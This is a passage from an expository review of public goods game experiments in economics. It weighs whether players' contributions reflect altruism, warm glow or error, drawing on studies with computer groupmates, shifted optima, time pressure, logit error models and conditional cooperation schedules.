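The method overstates confusion if people who understand the game have some reason to contribute when their groupmates are computers. Houser and Kurzban raised several such reasons themselves.

Some players in Houser and Kurzban's computer condition may contribute out of generosity to the experimenter or to future participants. A token in the group account pays the player half a cent instead of one cent, and the experimenter keeps the other half cent. Houser and Kurzban assumed that few people contributed for this reason. The payoffs support their assumption, because a player who gives up half a cent saves the experimenter only half a cent, so a pure altruist would have to care about the experimenter as much as about themselves. In the human condition, the same token gives the other players 1.5 cents in total.

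Generosity to the experimenter would discourage contributions in the human condition, where a kept token costs the experimenter one cent and a contributed token costs two. Someone who wanted to save the experimenter money would give to computers but not to people. This would lower the estimate of kindness by reducing contributions to people and raising the contributions to computers that are subtracted from them.

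People may also contribute when playing with computers out of habit or because of social norms. Houser and Kurzban knew who was playing with computers, so some players might have given a little to avoid looking greedy. Others may get a warm glow from anything that feels like contributing, whether or not it helps anyone. The method counts all these contributions as confusion, though a player who knows the cost and enjoys the feeling has made no mistake. Contributions made out of a cooperative habit are harder to classify. We could call them confusion because the player fails to see that the habit serves no purpose with computers, but the same habit might produce real kindness among people.

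Players might also doubt what they are told about the computers. Someone who suspects that the "computers" are people may give out of kindness, and someone who thinks the computers react to them may give strategically. Either way, the method would overestimate confusion. The sealed envelope addresses the second concern well, because players know they can catch the experimenter lying. It does less to show that nobody receives the computers' earnings.

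Burton-Chellew and Guérin took other precautions when they used computer groupmates to test participants' understanding before and after a game with people. They ran the experiment in a laboratory that forbids deception and told participants so. Participants then marked five statements about the situation true or false and saw the correct answers. The computers chose at random for a single round, so players had no earlier contributions to copy and no later rounds to influence. Burton-Chellew and Guérin still found widespread confusion, though a participant can answer such questions correctly and remain suspicious.

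Yamakawa and colleagues' results are the best evidence against all these objections. Their participants could also have been generous to the experimenter, worried about looking greedy or doubted the instructions, yet they gave almost nothing to computers. They were not unusually selfish, since those who played with a human partner gave 43 per cent. The detailed payoff table may have made players concentrate on their own earnings, as Yamakawa and colleagues acknowledge. But if habit or politeness explained most of the 28.6 per cent that Houser and Kurzban's players gave to computers, it should have produced more giving in this experiment too.

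The other experiments also suggest that giving to computers is mostly error. Ferraro and Vossler's players matched the computers' past contributions, which people who want to be polite to the experimenter have no obvious reason to do. Other experimenters found similar matching when they asked players in advance how much they would give for each possible contribution by the computers. Strømland and colleagues point out that the matching persisted in Wang and colleagues' experiment even though the players had passed a quiz on the payoffs. Habit is harder to rule out, because people who are used to matching others might also match a machine without thinking.

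### Whether the computer game is easier to understand

The method understates confusion if people find the game easier to understand when they play with computers. Houser and Kurzban thought this might be true of their design, because players who know what the computers will give can work out exactly what each choice will earn. If so, people playing with humans were more confused than those playing with computers, and the method counts some of that confusion as kindness. Ferraro and Vossler's twins did not have this advantage, because they learned the computers' contributions only after each round, as people do in the ordinary game.

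Mistakes that depend on groupmates being people disappear in both designs. A player who thinks "if I give, people like me will give" cannot sensibly apply this to a computer whose choices are already in an envelope. They may give when playing with people and keep everything when playing with computers, and the method then counts their mistake as kindness. Andreoni's rank payments had the same weakness. The assurance-game mistake probably survives better, because someone who thinks giving pays when others give can also make that mistake with generous computers.

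But the computer game may have been more confusing in one respect. Houser and Kurzban changed little in the instructions for the computer condition, which still described a group of four "players" and a return "for EVERY member of the group". They described the other players as robots that followed preset instructions, but the written text did not spell out that nobody would receive the robots' earnings. A reader could have thought those earnings mattered and given tokens to help the robots. In Ferraro and Vossler's version, players knew that the computers received no payoffs, yet they still gave about half as much to computers as to people. This misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 54 per cent.

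## Games in which a mistake can mean giving too little

Paying players by rank and replacing their groupmates with computers both remove reasons to be kind, but they may also change how well players understand the game. Other experimenters kept human groupmates and ordinary pay but changed the payoffs so that even a selfish player should contribute something and can mistakenly give too little or too much.

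### A selfish optimum above zero

In the ordinary game, every kept token is worth the same, so a selfish player who gains by keeping one token gains by keeping them all. This changes if each additional kept token is worth less than the one before. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each. A player who keeps k tokens earns 41k − k² from them, and each token in the group account earns every member 15.

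The first kept token is then worth 40, the second 38, and the kth 42 − 2k. A selfish player keeps a token if it is worth more than the 15 it would earn them in the group account. The thirteenth is worth 16 and the fourteenth 14, so the player keeps 13 tokens and gives 7. The equilibrium is therefore interior, and giving 7 is a dominant strategy because the others' contributions add to the player's earnings without changing what a kept token is worth.

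The group still does best if everyone gives everything, since a contributed token earns the four players 60 in total and no kept token is worth more than 40. Each player earns 784 if all four give 7 tokens and 1,200 if all four give 20. But a player who gives 7 while the others give 20 earns 1,369, so the player's interest still conflicts with the group's.

Keser (1996) ran a game of this form in *Voluntary contributions to a public good*. In groups of four, the selfish optimum was to contribute 7 of 20 tokens, or 35 per cent of the endowment.

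### What moving the optimum can show

A player who picks at random from 0 to 20 tokens gives 10 on average. That is 3 more than the selfish optimum in the example, so players who choose at random would still look generous. But if the experimenter raises the group account's return from 15 to 33, the selfish optimum rises to 16 tokens, and the same players look stingy. Kind players should give more than the optimum in both games.

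The table below shows what three kinds of player would give at different returns. The altruist values someone else's earnings a quarter as much as their own.

| Return per contributed token, to each member | Selfish player gives | Altruist gives | Random player gives, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| 21 | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| 27 | 13 | 20 | 10 |
| 33 | 16 | 20 | 10 |

Experimenters cannot distinguish kindness from random error using a single optimum below the midpoint, because both can raise average contributions above it. They need to put the optimum at the midpoint, where random errors cancel, or compare several optima. Laury and Holt (2008) reviewed these experiments in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* and noted that moving the equilibrium to the midpoint tends to reduce or neutralise the bias from errors.

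Contributions below the optimum must be mistakes unless the player is spiteful, because they reduce everyone's earnings. If the return is 15, a player who gives 5 tokens instead of 7 loses 4 and reduces each other player's earnings by 30. Neither a selfish player nor a kind one would choose this knowingly, but a spiteful player might accept the loss of 4 to get further ahead of the others.

### Giving close to half, wherever the optimum is

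Keser's players stayed in the same groups for 25 rounds and gave significantly more than the selfish optimum. They gave around 50 per cent of their endowment on average, and Keser thought this result was similar to those of ordinary public goods games.

Sefton and Steinberg (1996), in *Reward structures in public good experiments*, compared two versions of a game with the optimum at 25 per cent, shuffling groups of four over ten rounds. In one version, each player had a dominant strategy. In the other, the group account paid less per token as it filled up, so a player's best choice depended on what the others gave, and many combinations of contributions with the same total were equilibria. Players in the second version might give too much because they cannot work out the equilibrium or cannot coordinate on one. Sefton and Steinberg concluded that these problems explain at most a small part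 of the excess giving. But players can also misunderstand a game that has a dominant strategy, so their result does not rule out confusion in general.

Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund, in *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*, collected results from these and later experiments.

| Experiment | Selfish optimum, % of endowment | Choices exactly at the optimum, % |
|---|---|---|
| Keser | 35 | 27 |
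| Sefton and Steinberg, dominant strategy | 25 | 18 |
| Sefton and Steinberg, best choice depends on others | 25 | 12 |
| Willinger and Ziegelmeyer | 35, 50, 65, 80 | 17, 24, 30, 40 |
| Isaac and Walker | 19, 50, 80 | 12, 14, 20 |

Few players chose the optimum in any of these games. Menietti and colleagues also noted that the average contribution stayed around half the endowment whether the optimum was 20, 25, 35 or 50 per cent. Players who often chose at random would produce this pattern, whereas kind players should give more when the optimum is higher.

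Willinger and Ziegelmeyer's experiment, published in 2001, is the most useful of these because it moved the optimum across the midpoint in a game with a dominant strategy. Average contributions rose with the optimum, so players responded to the payoffs, but they gave significantly more than the optimum only at its lowest level, 35 per cent. With payoffs like those in our example, the altruist gives 6 tokens more than the optimum when it is 35 per cent, 8 when it is 50 per cent and 7 when it is 65 per cent. Kindness should therefore have been at least as easy to see at 50 and 65 per cent as at 35 per cent, and random errors should not have hidden it at 50 per cent. This suggests that much of the excess giving at 35 per cent was error. Some players may still have been kind, since a few generous players could go unnoticed in an average, and Willinger and Ziegelmeyer found that a model with both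 altruism and decision errors fitted their data well.

### Payoffs that make mistakes easier to spot

The rarity of optimal choices is weaker evidence of confusion than it seems, because players lose little by missing the optimum slightly. In our example, a player loses the square of the distance from 7 tokens, so giving 8 loses 1 and giving 10 loses 9, out of earnings of at least 469. Giving 8 instead of 7 also earns the other three players 45 more between them. Players will therefore miss the optimum on purpose if they care even slightly about the others, or by accident if they don't think a unit or two is worth the effort.

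Menietti and colleagues made a similar criticism, adding that players find curved payoffs hard to read. They instead build the payoffs from straight segments, so that each extra dollar has a fixed effect until the player reaches a threshold. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018), in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, used payoffs of this kind at the University of Pittsburgh. Players were in groups of four, and each had $10 and could give any whole-dollar amount of it. A player earned the most by giving $3 in the Low version and $7 in the High version, while the group earned the most in both if everyone gave $9. A tutorial taught players to read an on-screen table of the earnings from each choice.

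| Dollar contributed | Effect on the giver, Low | Effect on the giver, High | Effect on each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 3rd | +$1.45 | +$0.12 | +$0.25 |
| 4th to 7th | −$0.25 | +$0.25 | +$0.25 |
| 8th and 9th | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.25 |
| 10th | −$3.25 | −$1.25 | +$0.25 |

A contribution of $4, $5 or $6 is generous in the Low version, because the giver loses money and the others gain. In the High version the same contribution is a mistake, because giving $7 would earn everyone more.

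In the first round, 35 per cent of the 80 Low players and 36 per cent of the 80 High players chose the optimum exactly. The average contribution was $5.06 in the Low version, well above the optimum, and $6.57 in the High version, slightly below it. Recalde and colleagues left out everyone who gave exactly $3 or $7. The distributions of the remaining contributions did not differ significantly between the two versions, although giving $4 to $6 was generous in the Low version and wasteful in the High version. The researchers took this to mean that much of the apparent generosity in the Low version was error.

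Pure guesswork does not fit these data either. Random choices that avoid $3 and $7 average $5, but the remaining players gave an average of $6.10 in the Low version and $6.47 in the High version. The extra giving could be kindness, or it could come from players who understood enough to avoid the most expensive mistakes. Only four of the 80 Low players gave less than $3, whereas about 22 would have done so if they had all chosen at random.

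We can use the two versions to roughly estimate how much of the giving was kindness. Suppose kindness raises contributions by the same amount in both versions, and error pulls them towards the middle by the same amount. Players gave $2.06 more than the optimum in the Low version and $0.43 less in the High version. Kindness would then add about $0.82 and error would move contributions by about $1.25, so kindness would explain about 40 per cent of the excess in the Low version. This is our own calculation, and both assumptions are doubtful. Kind players had less scope to be generous in the High version, where only the eighth and ninth dollars helped the group at the giver's expense, and each cost 50 cents. This makes the estimate of kindness too low. But players in the Low version had a strong reason not to give less than $3, so their errors probably went upwards more often, which makes the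 estimate too high.

Recalde and colleagues then had players repeat the game for ten rounds in shuffled groups. Across all versions, played by 400 people in total, contributions fell towards $3 in the Low games and rose towards $7 in the High games. By round seven, the median player chose the optimum in both. From the first round to the last, the share of optimal choices rose from 28 to 68 per cent, and that of mistakes fell from 30 to 9 per cent.

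Contributions rise in the High games, which bears on why they usually fall in public goods games. Reciprocators who lose patience with free riders could explain falling contributions but not rising ones. Correcting mistakes explains both, whereas an explanation based on generosity would need people to become more generous in the High games and less generous in the Low games. Some of the decline in the ordinary game could still come from reciprocators losing patience while others learn.

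Players also chose the optimum far more often in these games than in the curved ones. Menietti and colleagues pooled several experiments with payoffs made of straight segments and found that players chose the optimum 70 per cent of the time in pairs, 51 per cent in the Low game for four and 59 per cent in the High game for four. In pairs, with an optimum of $3, players gave $3.18 on average, too close to the optimum to count as over-contribution. In Low groups of four they gave $4.08 on average, and the average stayed above the optimum in every round, even after the median had reached it. So some players kept giving more than was best for them when three others would benefit, though the games for pairs and for fours also differed in other ways.

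Recalde and colleagues acknowledge that payoff tables may lead people to calculate and pay less attention to others. If so, players may have been less kind in these games than in an ordinary one, just as in Yamakawa and colleagues' experiment with computers.

### When a selfish player should give everything

In *Resistance to extreme strategies, rather than prosocial preferences, can explain human cooperation*, Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2010) changed the game so that selfish players did best by contributing their whole endowment. Kind players should do the same, because their contributions also help the others. People gave more than in the ordinary game but not everything, and they still saw their groupmates as competitors.

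Kümmerli and colleagues argued that neither selfishness nor concern for others can explain this. They suggested that people have psychological drives that keep them from being completely selfish or completely cooperative. If so, the same drives would make selfish people give something in the ordinary game.

But mistakes or spite could also explain why players gave too little, as in Saijo and Nakamura's similar game. The players saw one another as competitors, which fits spite, although someone who mistakes the game for a contest is also confused.

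Recalde and colleagues ran a simpler game. Each player had $8, and a contributed dollar paid 50 cents to every member of a group of four. In one version there was no other return, so players earned the most by giving nothing. In the other, the giver also received a bonus of 60 cents per dollar, so each contributed dollar earned them $1.10 and they did best by giving everything. The 40 players without the bonus and the 36 with it gave similar amounts in the first round, and each of $0 and $8 was about as common in one version as in the other. This looks like inattention to the payoffs rather than spite, since spiteful players should give no more than selfish ones when giving loses them money.

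Over the following rounds, players without the bonus learned to give nothing. Only a quarter of players with the bonus gave all $8 in the first round, and the same share did in the last. Recalde and colleagues suggested that giving everything, though the best choice, may have been unattractive because it leaves a player with less than the others. Someone who gives $8 while three others give nothing earns $8.80, and each of the others earns $12.

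The High game with an optimum of $7 supports this explanation. A player who withholds the seventh dollar in that game loses 25 cents and costs each of the others 25 cents, so cannot get ahead. In the bonus game, withholding a dollar costs the player 10 cents and each of the others 50 cents. Players moved up to the optimum in the $7 game but not in the bonus game, as we would expect if rivalry keeps people from giving when they can get ahead at little cost. The games differ in other respects, including the payoff table, so this comparison is only suggestive. Rivalry cannot easily explain why players in the $7 game at first gave $4 to $6, so that shortfall is better evidence of error.

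### Whether quick decisions are kinder

Recalde and colleagues designed their experiment to settle a different dispute, about whether people are generous by instinct. In 2012 Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people who decided faster in a public goods game gave more. According to *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, they gave each member of a four-person group 40 units and doubled the contributions. Rand and colleagues interpreted the result as a conflict between a quick, intuitive system that favours cooperation and a slow, calculating one that favours selfishness. They then imposed time limits to test whether deciding faster makes people give more.

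Hurried people may make more mistakes, which look like generosity in the ordinary game. If quick decisions are generous, fast players should give more than slow ones whether the optimum is low or high. If quick decisions are careless, fast players should give more when the optimum is low and less when it is high.

Recalde and colleagues found the second pattern. They classed players as fast if they took less than the median time, 41.5 seconds.

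| Average contribution in the first round | Low (optimum $3) | High (optimum $7) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast players | $5.54 | $6.08 |
| Slow players | $4.56 | $7.05 |

Fast players' average contributions did not differ significantly between the two games, as though they had not understood the payoffs, while slow players' averages differed by about $2.50. Fast players also made 24 of the 33 choices that were bad for both the player and the group.

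People who decide fast may differ from people who decide slowly, so Recalde and colleagues also assigned 160 new participants to decide either within 35 seconds or after 35 seconds. They changed the payoffs so that giving $10 was also bad for everyone. The hurried players gave $5.85 in the Low version and $5.55 in the High version, while those who had to wait gave $5.43 and $7.38. Time pressure made people less responsive to the payoffs but had little effect on giving in the Low version.

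These results show that error can create a link between speed and generosity, but they do not show that it created the link Rand, Greene and Nowak found. In Recalde and colleagues' version of the ordinary game, without the bonus, fast players gave $3.41 and slow players gave $4.09, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading a large payoff table in 35 seconds is also a different task from answering a simple question in a few seconds.

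Goeschl and Lohse's *Cooperation in Public Good Games. Calculated or Confused?* (2018) used the ordinary game with a much shorter time limit of seven seconds. The 348 participants, recruited at the University of Heidelberg, played in groups of four with 20 tokens each and m at 0.5. Everyone played both with people and with computers, so the experimenters could test whether time pressure made people more likely to give to computers. The computers' contributions were on a covered poster in the room, which the experimenters uncovered at the end.

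Among those who played with people first, players without a time limit gave an average of 56 per cent of their tokens, while hurried players gave 47 per cent. This difference was only weakly significant, but the share who gave nothing was significantly higher among hurried players, at 22 per cent compared with 12 per cent. Goeschl and Lohse concluded that people cooperate because they have thought about it, not by instinct.

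Other experiments cast doubt on instinctive generosity. Goeschl and Lohse describe an analysis of 51 studies, which found that encouraging intuition raised cooperation by about 4 percentage points on average, with wide variation between studies. They also describe a later project that combined 21 attempts to repeat the original time-limit experiment and found little support for its result. The original effect seems to have come mostly from leaving out the many people who missed the time limit, because the hurried players who remained were no longer comparable with the players who had time to think.

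Carelessness under time pressure could lower giving as well as raise it. Goeschl and Lohse's unhurried players gave slightly more than half of their tokens, so random choices under pressure would pull the average down towards 50 per cent. The share of players who split their tokens equally did double under pressure, from 11 to 22 per cent. But random choice from 21 possible amounts would not explain why the share who gave nothing rose to 22 per cent.

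The computer game is better evidence against this explanation. Nearly half of the participants gave something to the computers, but hurried players were no more likely to do so. Time pressure also reduced what participants gave to other people, mainly among those who gave nothing to the computers, whose contributions are the most likely to be deliberate. An experiment that doesn't separate them from participants who gave to the computers could find different effects of time pressure depending on how many of its participants are confused.

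Goeschl and Lohse later tried harsher penalties for missing the time limit, with 118 more participants. Late players either lost their whole fee for turning up or were shut out of the game. Hurried players still did not give more, but there were signs that the stricter limits made people more confused. When late players were shut out, the fall in giving was also no longer concentrated among those who had understood the game.

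## Estimating altruism and error from choices at different payoffs

A statistical model that combined altruism with decision errors fitted Willinger and Ziegelmeyer's data. Other economists have designed experiments around such models. They have the same people choose at many different payoffs, varying what a contribution costs the giver and what it is worth to the others, and then estimate how strong altruism and error must be to produce those choices.

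### A model with altruism, warm glow and error

Suppose that giving a token costs the giver c, after counting what comes back from the group account, and pays b to each of the other n − 1 members. In the ordinary game c is 1 − m and b is m, but an experimenter can set the two separately. Each token given then changes the player's utility, which is how much the player values the outcome, by:

change in utility per token = −c + α × (n − 1) × b + g

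Here α is altruism, the value a player puts on a cent for someone else relative to a cent of their own, and g is the warm glow from giving one token. Both are zero for a selfish player.

Someone who never made errors would give everything if this sum were positive and nothing if it were negative. Most people give something in between, so economists add error to the model, often through the logit rule. Under this rule, the chance that a player gives x tokens is proportional to exp(utility of giving x / μ), where μ is the amount of error. Mistakes that lose more utility are therefore rarer. Players almost always make the best choice when μ is close to zero and choose almost at random when it is very large.

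Take a purely selfish player with 10 tokens who loses 0.5 on each token given.

| Noise μ | Chance of giving nothing | Average gift, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 12% | 4.5 |

This player also responds to incentives. If m rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a token costs 0.2 instead of 0.5, and with μ at 2 the average gift rises from 2.8 to 4.0 tokens because each mistake loses less money. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) proved in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games* that, in general, selfish players who make logit errors give more when m is higher, give the same whatever the size of the group, and give less than half of their endowment on average. So the usual rise in giving with the MPCR is not by itself evidence of kindness.

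Only an altruist responds to group size or to b. If the same player valued others' earnings at a tenth of their own, they would give 3.4 tokens in a group of four and 4.8 in a group of ten. Warm glow is harder to tell from error, because both make giving rise as the cost falls. But a selfish player gives half their tokens on average when giving costs nothing, however noisy their choices are, while someone with a warm glow still gives half at a cost of g. To measure warm glow, experimenters therefore need to find the cost at which players switch from mostly giving to mostly keeping.

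Anderson and colleagues point out that the same mathematics describes people who miscalculate and people who act on tastes the economist has not observed, so the noise term does not directly measure confusion.

### Warm glow and error, but little altruism

Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, looked for this switching point among 48 economics students in Barcelona. Players were in groups of four and had nine tokens a round. A contributed token paid every member 6 points in some games and 10 in others. A kept token paid its owner between 1 and 20 points, drawn at random for each player every round. When a kept token paid its owner less than a contributed one, the player earned the most by contributing everything, so players could err by giving too little as well as too much.

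The selfish switching point misclassified the fewest choices. Palfrey and Prisbrey also estimated a switching point for each player in each ten-round game. About 30 per cent of these were exactly selfish, and two thirds were within three points of the selfish one. The rest were split evenly between generous and spiteful.

They then left out the rounds in which players earned more by giving than by keeping their tokens. The remaining data contained about as much excess giving as earlier experiments had found, and contributions declined significantly over time. In the full data, players gave 3.6 of their nine tokens in both the first and second half of each game, while their choices followed the payoffs more closely with practice. The usual excess and decline thus appeared only when the one possible error was giving too much.

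A similar experiment at the California Institute of Technology, with group returns of 3, 6, 10 and 15 points, gave a slightly different answer. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993) first described it in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*. Players wrongly kept tokens only 4 per cent of the time when giving would earn them more, but they often gave when it would not. One estimate put the switching point at 1.6 times the group return for players new to a game and 1.4 times for those playing it again. In *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997) attributed this giving to a warm glow that varied between people and was small on average, and they rejected altruism as an explanation. Anderson and colleagues put the warm glow at about 2.2 points per token overall and 1.6 among experienced players. A taste for giving has little reason to weaken after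 ten rounds of practice, so some of the measured warm glow may have been error too. Cotten and colleagues note that Palfrey and Prisbrey used their model to attribute "well over half" of the giving in Isaac, Walker and Thomas's early experiments to error.

### Altruism and error, but no warm glow

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, varied the return to the giver and the return to the others separately. Each of their 32 students received a handout with ten decisions, each about how to divide 25 tokens between keeping and contributing. A kept token paid 5 cents. A contributed token returned 2 or 4 cents to the giver, for a net cost of 3 cents or 1 cent, and paid each other member between 2 and 12 cents. Groups had two or four members. Nobody learned what the others had chosen until the end, when a die roll determined which decision counted.

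Average giving ranged from 4.9 to 14.5 tokens. The cost to the giver had the largest effect, but players also generally gave more when the others received more and when the group was larger. A model with only error and warm glow cannot explain the last two effects. Goeree and colleagues estimated α at 0.10, so a typical player would give up at most 10 cents to earn someone else a dollar, and μ at 19 cents. When they added warm glow to the model, the estimate for warm glow was slightly negative and not significant.

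They did not say how much of the giving came from error, but we can work it out from their estimates. If we set α to zero and leave μ at 19, the model predicts an average of 8.4 tokens across the ten decisions, compared with the 10.4 that players gave. Error alone would thus produce about 80 per cent of the giving, if we count everything the model leaves out as error. The altruism is statistically significant but explains much less of the giving than error does.

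### Why the designs gave opposite answers

Palfrey and Prisbrey kept the group size at four and mainly varied what a kept token was worth. In this design, altruism and warm glow lead to nearly the same choices. Anderson and colleagues compared Palfrey and Prisbrey's warm glow of 2.2 points with an α of 0.067, which they had estimated from other experiments. The table gives the highest token value at which each kind of player would contribute if they made no errors.

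| Group return per token | With warm glow of 2.2 points | With altruism of 0.067 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 12.0 |
| 15 | 17.2 | 18.0 |

Token values were whole numbers, so the two rules clearly differ at only three of the 80 combinations of group return and token value: a return of 3 with a token worth 4 or 5, and a return of 6 with a token worth 8. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the disagreement was "more illusory than real" and added that, at the first of these combinations, a player's choice changed their earnings by less than two cents.

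Anderson and colleagues based their own estimate on experiments by Isaac, Walker and colleagues in which the group size did vary. At an m of 0.3, average giving in the last five rounds rose from 6 per cent of the endowment in groups of four to 23 per cent in groups of ten and 58 per cent in groups of forty. Warm glow cannot explain this increase, so the kindness appeared in the model as altruism. But at an m of 0.75, group size made no difference, and Anderson and colleagues found no altruism when they used only those data. When they included both altruism and warm glow, the two estimates had a correlation of −0.98, so raising one and lowering the other would barely change the model's fit.

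Goeree and colleagues' design has the opposite weakness. They varied group size and the return to other players widely, which made altruism easy to detect. But their players faced only two costs of giving, and never a decision in which giving earned them more than keeping. Each experiment was best suited to detecting the kind of kindness its researchers reported.

### The same "altruism" towards computers

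Cotten and colleagues reran Goeree and colleagues' experiment with 53 students at the University of Tennessee. Twenty-three played with people and 30 with computers. Those playing with people contributed an average of 8.8 tokens, and those playing with computers contributed 6.7.

Giving also changed across decisions in nearly the same way whether the partners were people or computers. When the partner's return rose from 2 to 12 cents a token in groups of two, giving to people rose by 7.1 tokens and giving to computers by 6.7. The altruism estimate was 0.054 for people and 0.034 for computers, and both were significantly above zero. Taken literally, the estimate for computers means that players would give up three or four cents for a computer to receive a dollar. The two estimates did not differ significantly, although with so few players a test could easily miss a real difference.

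Cotten and colleagues propose that confused players take the others' return as a cue and give more when it goes up. In the model, the others' return appears only in the altruism term, so anything that makes giving rise with this return, whether concern for the others or a misreading of the instructions, raises the estimate of α. A significant α therefore shows that giving follows the return to others, but not why it does. Laury and Taylor's estimates, which hardly predicted who would pay for trees, came from this model.

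A result that Goeree and colleagues' simple model could not explain also supports this explanation. A pure altruist should be indifferent between giving one person 6 cents and giving three people 2 cents each, but players gave more when a single person got the whole sum. Goeree and colleagues proposed that altruism is not linear, so that what people will give up depends on how much they and the others already earn. Cotten and colleagues found the same pattern even when people played with computers.

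| Cost per token to giver | Return to others per token | Goeree and colleagues, people | Cotten and colleagues, people | Cotten and colleagues, computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 6 cents to one | 7.7 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| 3 cents | 2 cents to each of three | 4.9 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| 1 cent | 6 cents to one | 11.7 | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| 1 cent | 2 cents to each of three | 10.7 | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| 1 cent | 12 cents to one | 14.5 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
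| 1 cent | 4 cents to each of three | 10.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

Players who treat the printed return as a hint would behave like this, because 6 is bigger than 2. The behavior is hard to explain by any form of altruism when the partner is a machine.

The wording of the instructions weakens the comparison. Players in the computer condition read that the virtual player would "earn" (in quotation marks) a certain amount for each token they invested. As with Houser and Kurzban's instructions, this wording may have led a few players to give tokens to help the machine.

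Cotten and colleagues also used the rerun to question the effect of the MPCR. Two of the ten decisions were ordinary four-player public goods games, one with m = 0.4 and the other with m = 0.8. Doubling the return raised giving by 4.7 tokens among people playing with people and by 5.0 among those playing with computers, where nobody else could benefit. Cues aren't needed to explain this increase. Using the paper's estimate of noise in the computer condition, the logit rule predicts that selfish players would give 3.5 tokens at the lower return and 8.1 at the higher one, close to the actual 2.7 and 7.7.

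Some kindness remains, since players gave about two tokens more to people than to computers. But the difference did not grow with the benefit to others. In groups of two, it was 1.1 tokens when the partner received 2 cents and 1.5 when the partner received 12. In groups of four, it was 3.1 tokens at 2 cents and 1.7 at 6. This looks more like warm glow than altruism, the reverse of what Goeree and colleagues concluded, though a sample of 53 people is too small to be sure.

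### When each player sees only one return

In the experiments above, the same people faced several returns, but *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) gave each participant a single decision at a single return. In the main study, raising m from 0.4 to 0.8 changed average contributions by −0.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0). In another version, which also halved the endowment, the change was 4.7 points, also not significant. A second study, with 640 contributors in a more complicated game, found no effect either. Earlier experiments with repeated play had found differences of 17 to 30 points in the first round.

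Pure altruism does not easily explain this result. In a group of four, someone who values others' earnings at a quarter of their own should give nothing when m is 0.4 and everything when it is 0.8. Warm glow also predicts more giving at the higher m, because each token given costs two thirds less.

The logit model of error also predicts a rise, but perhaps one too small to detect. If selfish players' choices were noisy enough for them to give 45 per cent of their endowment at the lower return, they would give only about 48 per cent at the higher one, because they would hardly respond to payoffs. They would also choose almost at random, which is unlikely given how unevenly the actual contributions were spread.

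Following cues fits the results better, because participants with ten decisions on one handout can see that one return is higher than another, while participants with one decision have no other return to compare theirs with. But well-informed altruists may also need a comparison before they recognise a good return. The participants had at least noticed the number, since they had to enter it correctly in a comprehension question before continuing.

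The experimenters argued against confusion because people's stated motives matched their behaviour. Those who said they wanted to increase everyone's welfare gave 24 points more, and those who mistrusted the others gave 15 points less. The experimenters attributed the missing effect to expectations. Participants expected others to give about the same at both returns, and gave more themselves when they expected more from others. Reciprocity would produce this pattern, but so would mistaking the game for an assurance game, and players who made that mistake would also have reason to mention mistrust.

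## Contribution schedules with human and computer groupmates

People tend to give more when they expect their groupmates to give more, as participants did in the 2024 single-decision study. But in an ordinary game, the experimenter sees one contribution from each player and has to guess the reason for it. A player who gives nothing may be selfish, or may be happy to match the others but expect them to give nothing. To avoid this guesswork, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked players in advance how much they would give for each amount the others might give. Economists call this the strategy method, and its results became an important part of the case that most people are fair-minded. Critics later used the method with computers as groupmates and got much the same answers.

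### How the method works

Fischbacher and colleagues recruited 44 first-year students in Zurich, none of whom studied economics, and put them in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and m was 0.4. The students read the instructions and correctly answered ten control questions about the payoffs. They then made two decisions, with no time limit and without knowing what anyone else had chosen.

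One decision was an ordinary contribution, which the experimenters called unconditional. For the other, the students filled in a table with how many tokens they would give for each average contribution the other three members might make, from 0 to 20 tokens. These 21 answers make up a player's contribution schedule.

The experimenters designed the payment so that any row of the table could affect how much real money a student earned. After everyone had decided, a participant rolled a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That member contributed according to the table, and the other three made their unconditional contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth member had written 5 in the row for 6. The group account then held 23 tokens and paid 9.2 to each member. The fourth member kept 15 tokens and earned 24.2, while the one who gave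 4 earned 25.2. Each student had a one in four chance that the table would set their contribution, and could not know which row would apply.

If the others give a tokens on average and a player gives g, the player earns:

20 + 1.2 × a − 0.6 × g

Each contributed token costs the player 0.6 in every row, so a selfish player who understands the game enters zero in all 21 rows. Someone who wants equal earnings should match the others' average, entering 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20.

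### Sorting people into types

Half of the students (22 of 44) gave more as their groupmates gave more, and the experimenters called them conditional cooperators. Four of them matched their groupmates' average exactly. Most of the other 18 gave less, and only 12 per cent of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the average. Another 13 students wrote zero in every row and were classed as free riders. Six had hump-shaped schedules, which rose with the groupmates' average up to about 10 tokens and then fell. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

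The free riders' unconditional contributions averaged 2 tokens, although they had said they would give nothing whatever the others gave. A selfish player might give something in the hope that the member whose contribution is set by the table would follow, but this loses money. Giving three extra tokens raises the average that this member responds to by one, so even a member who matches exactly adds only one token. The giver loses 1.8 on the three tokens and gets 0.4 back. Some of these students may have miscalculated, or they may have felt differently about giving first than about answering a gift.

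Other researchers repeated the experiment many times, but they did not always define the types in the same way. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) collected 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants and classified all the participants by one refined set of definitions. Free riders give nothing in any row. Conditional cooperators' entries have a correlation above 0.5 with the others' contributions, and they give more when the others give everything than they do on average across the rows. By these definitions, an average of 62 per cent of participants were conditional cooperators.

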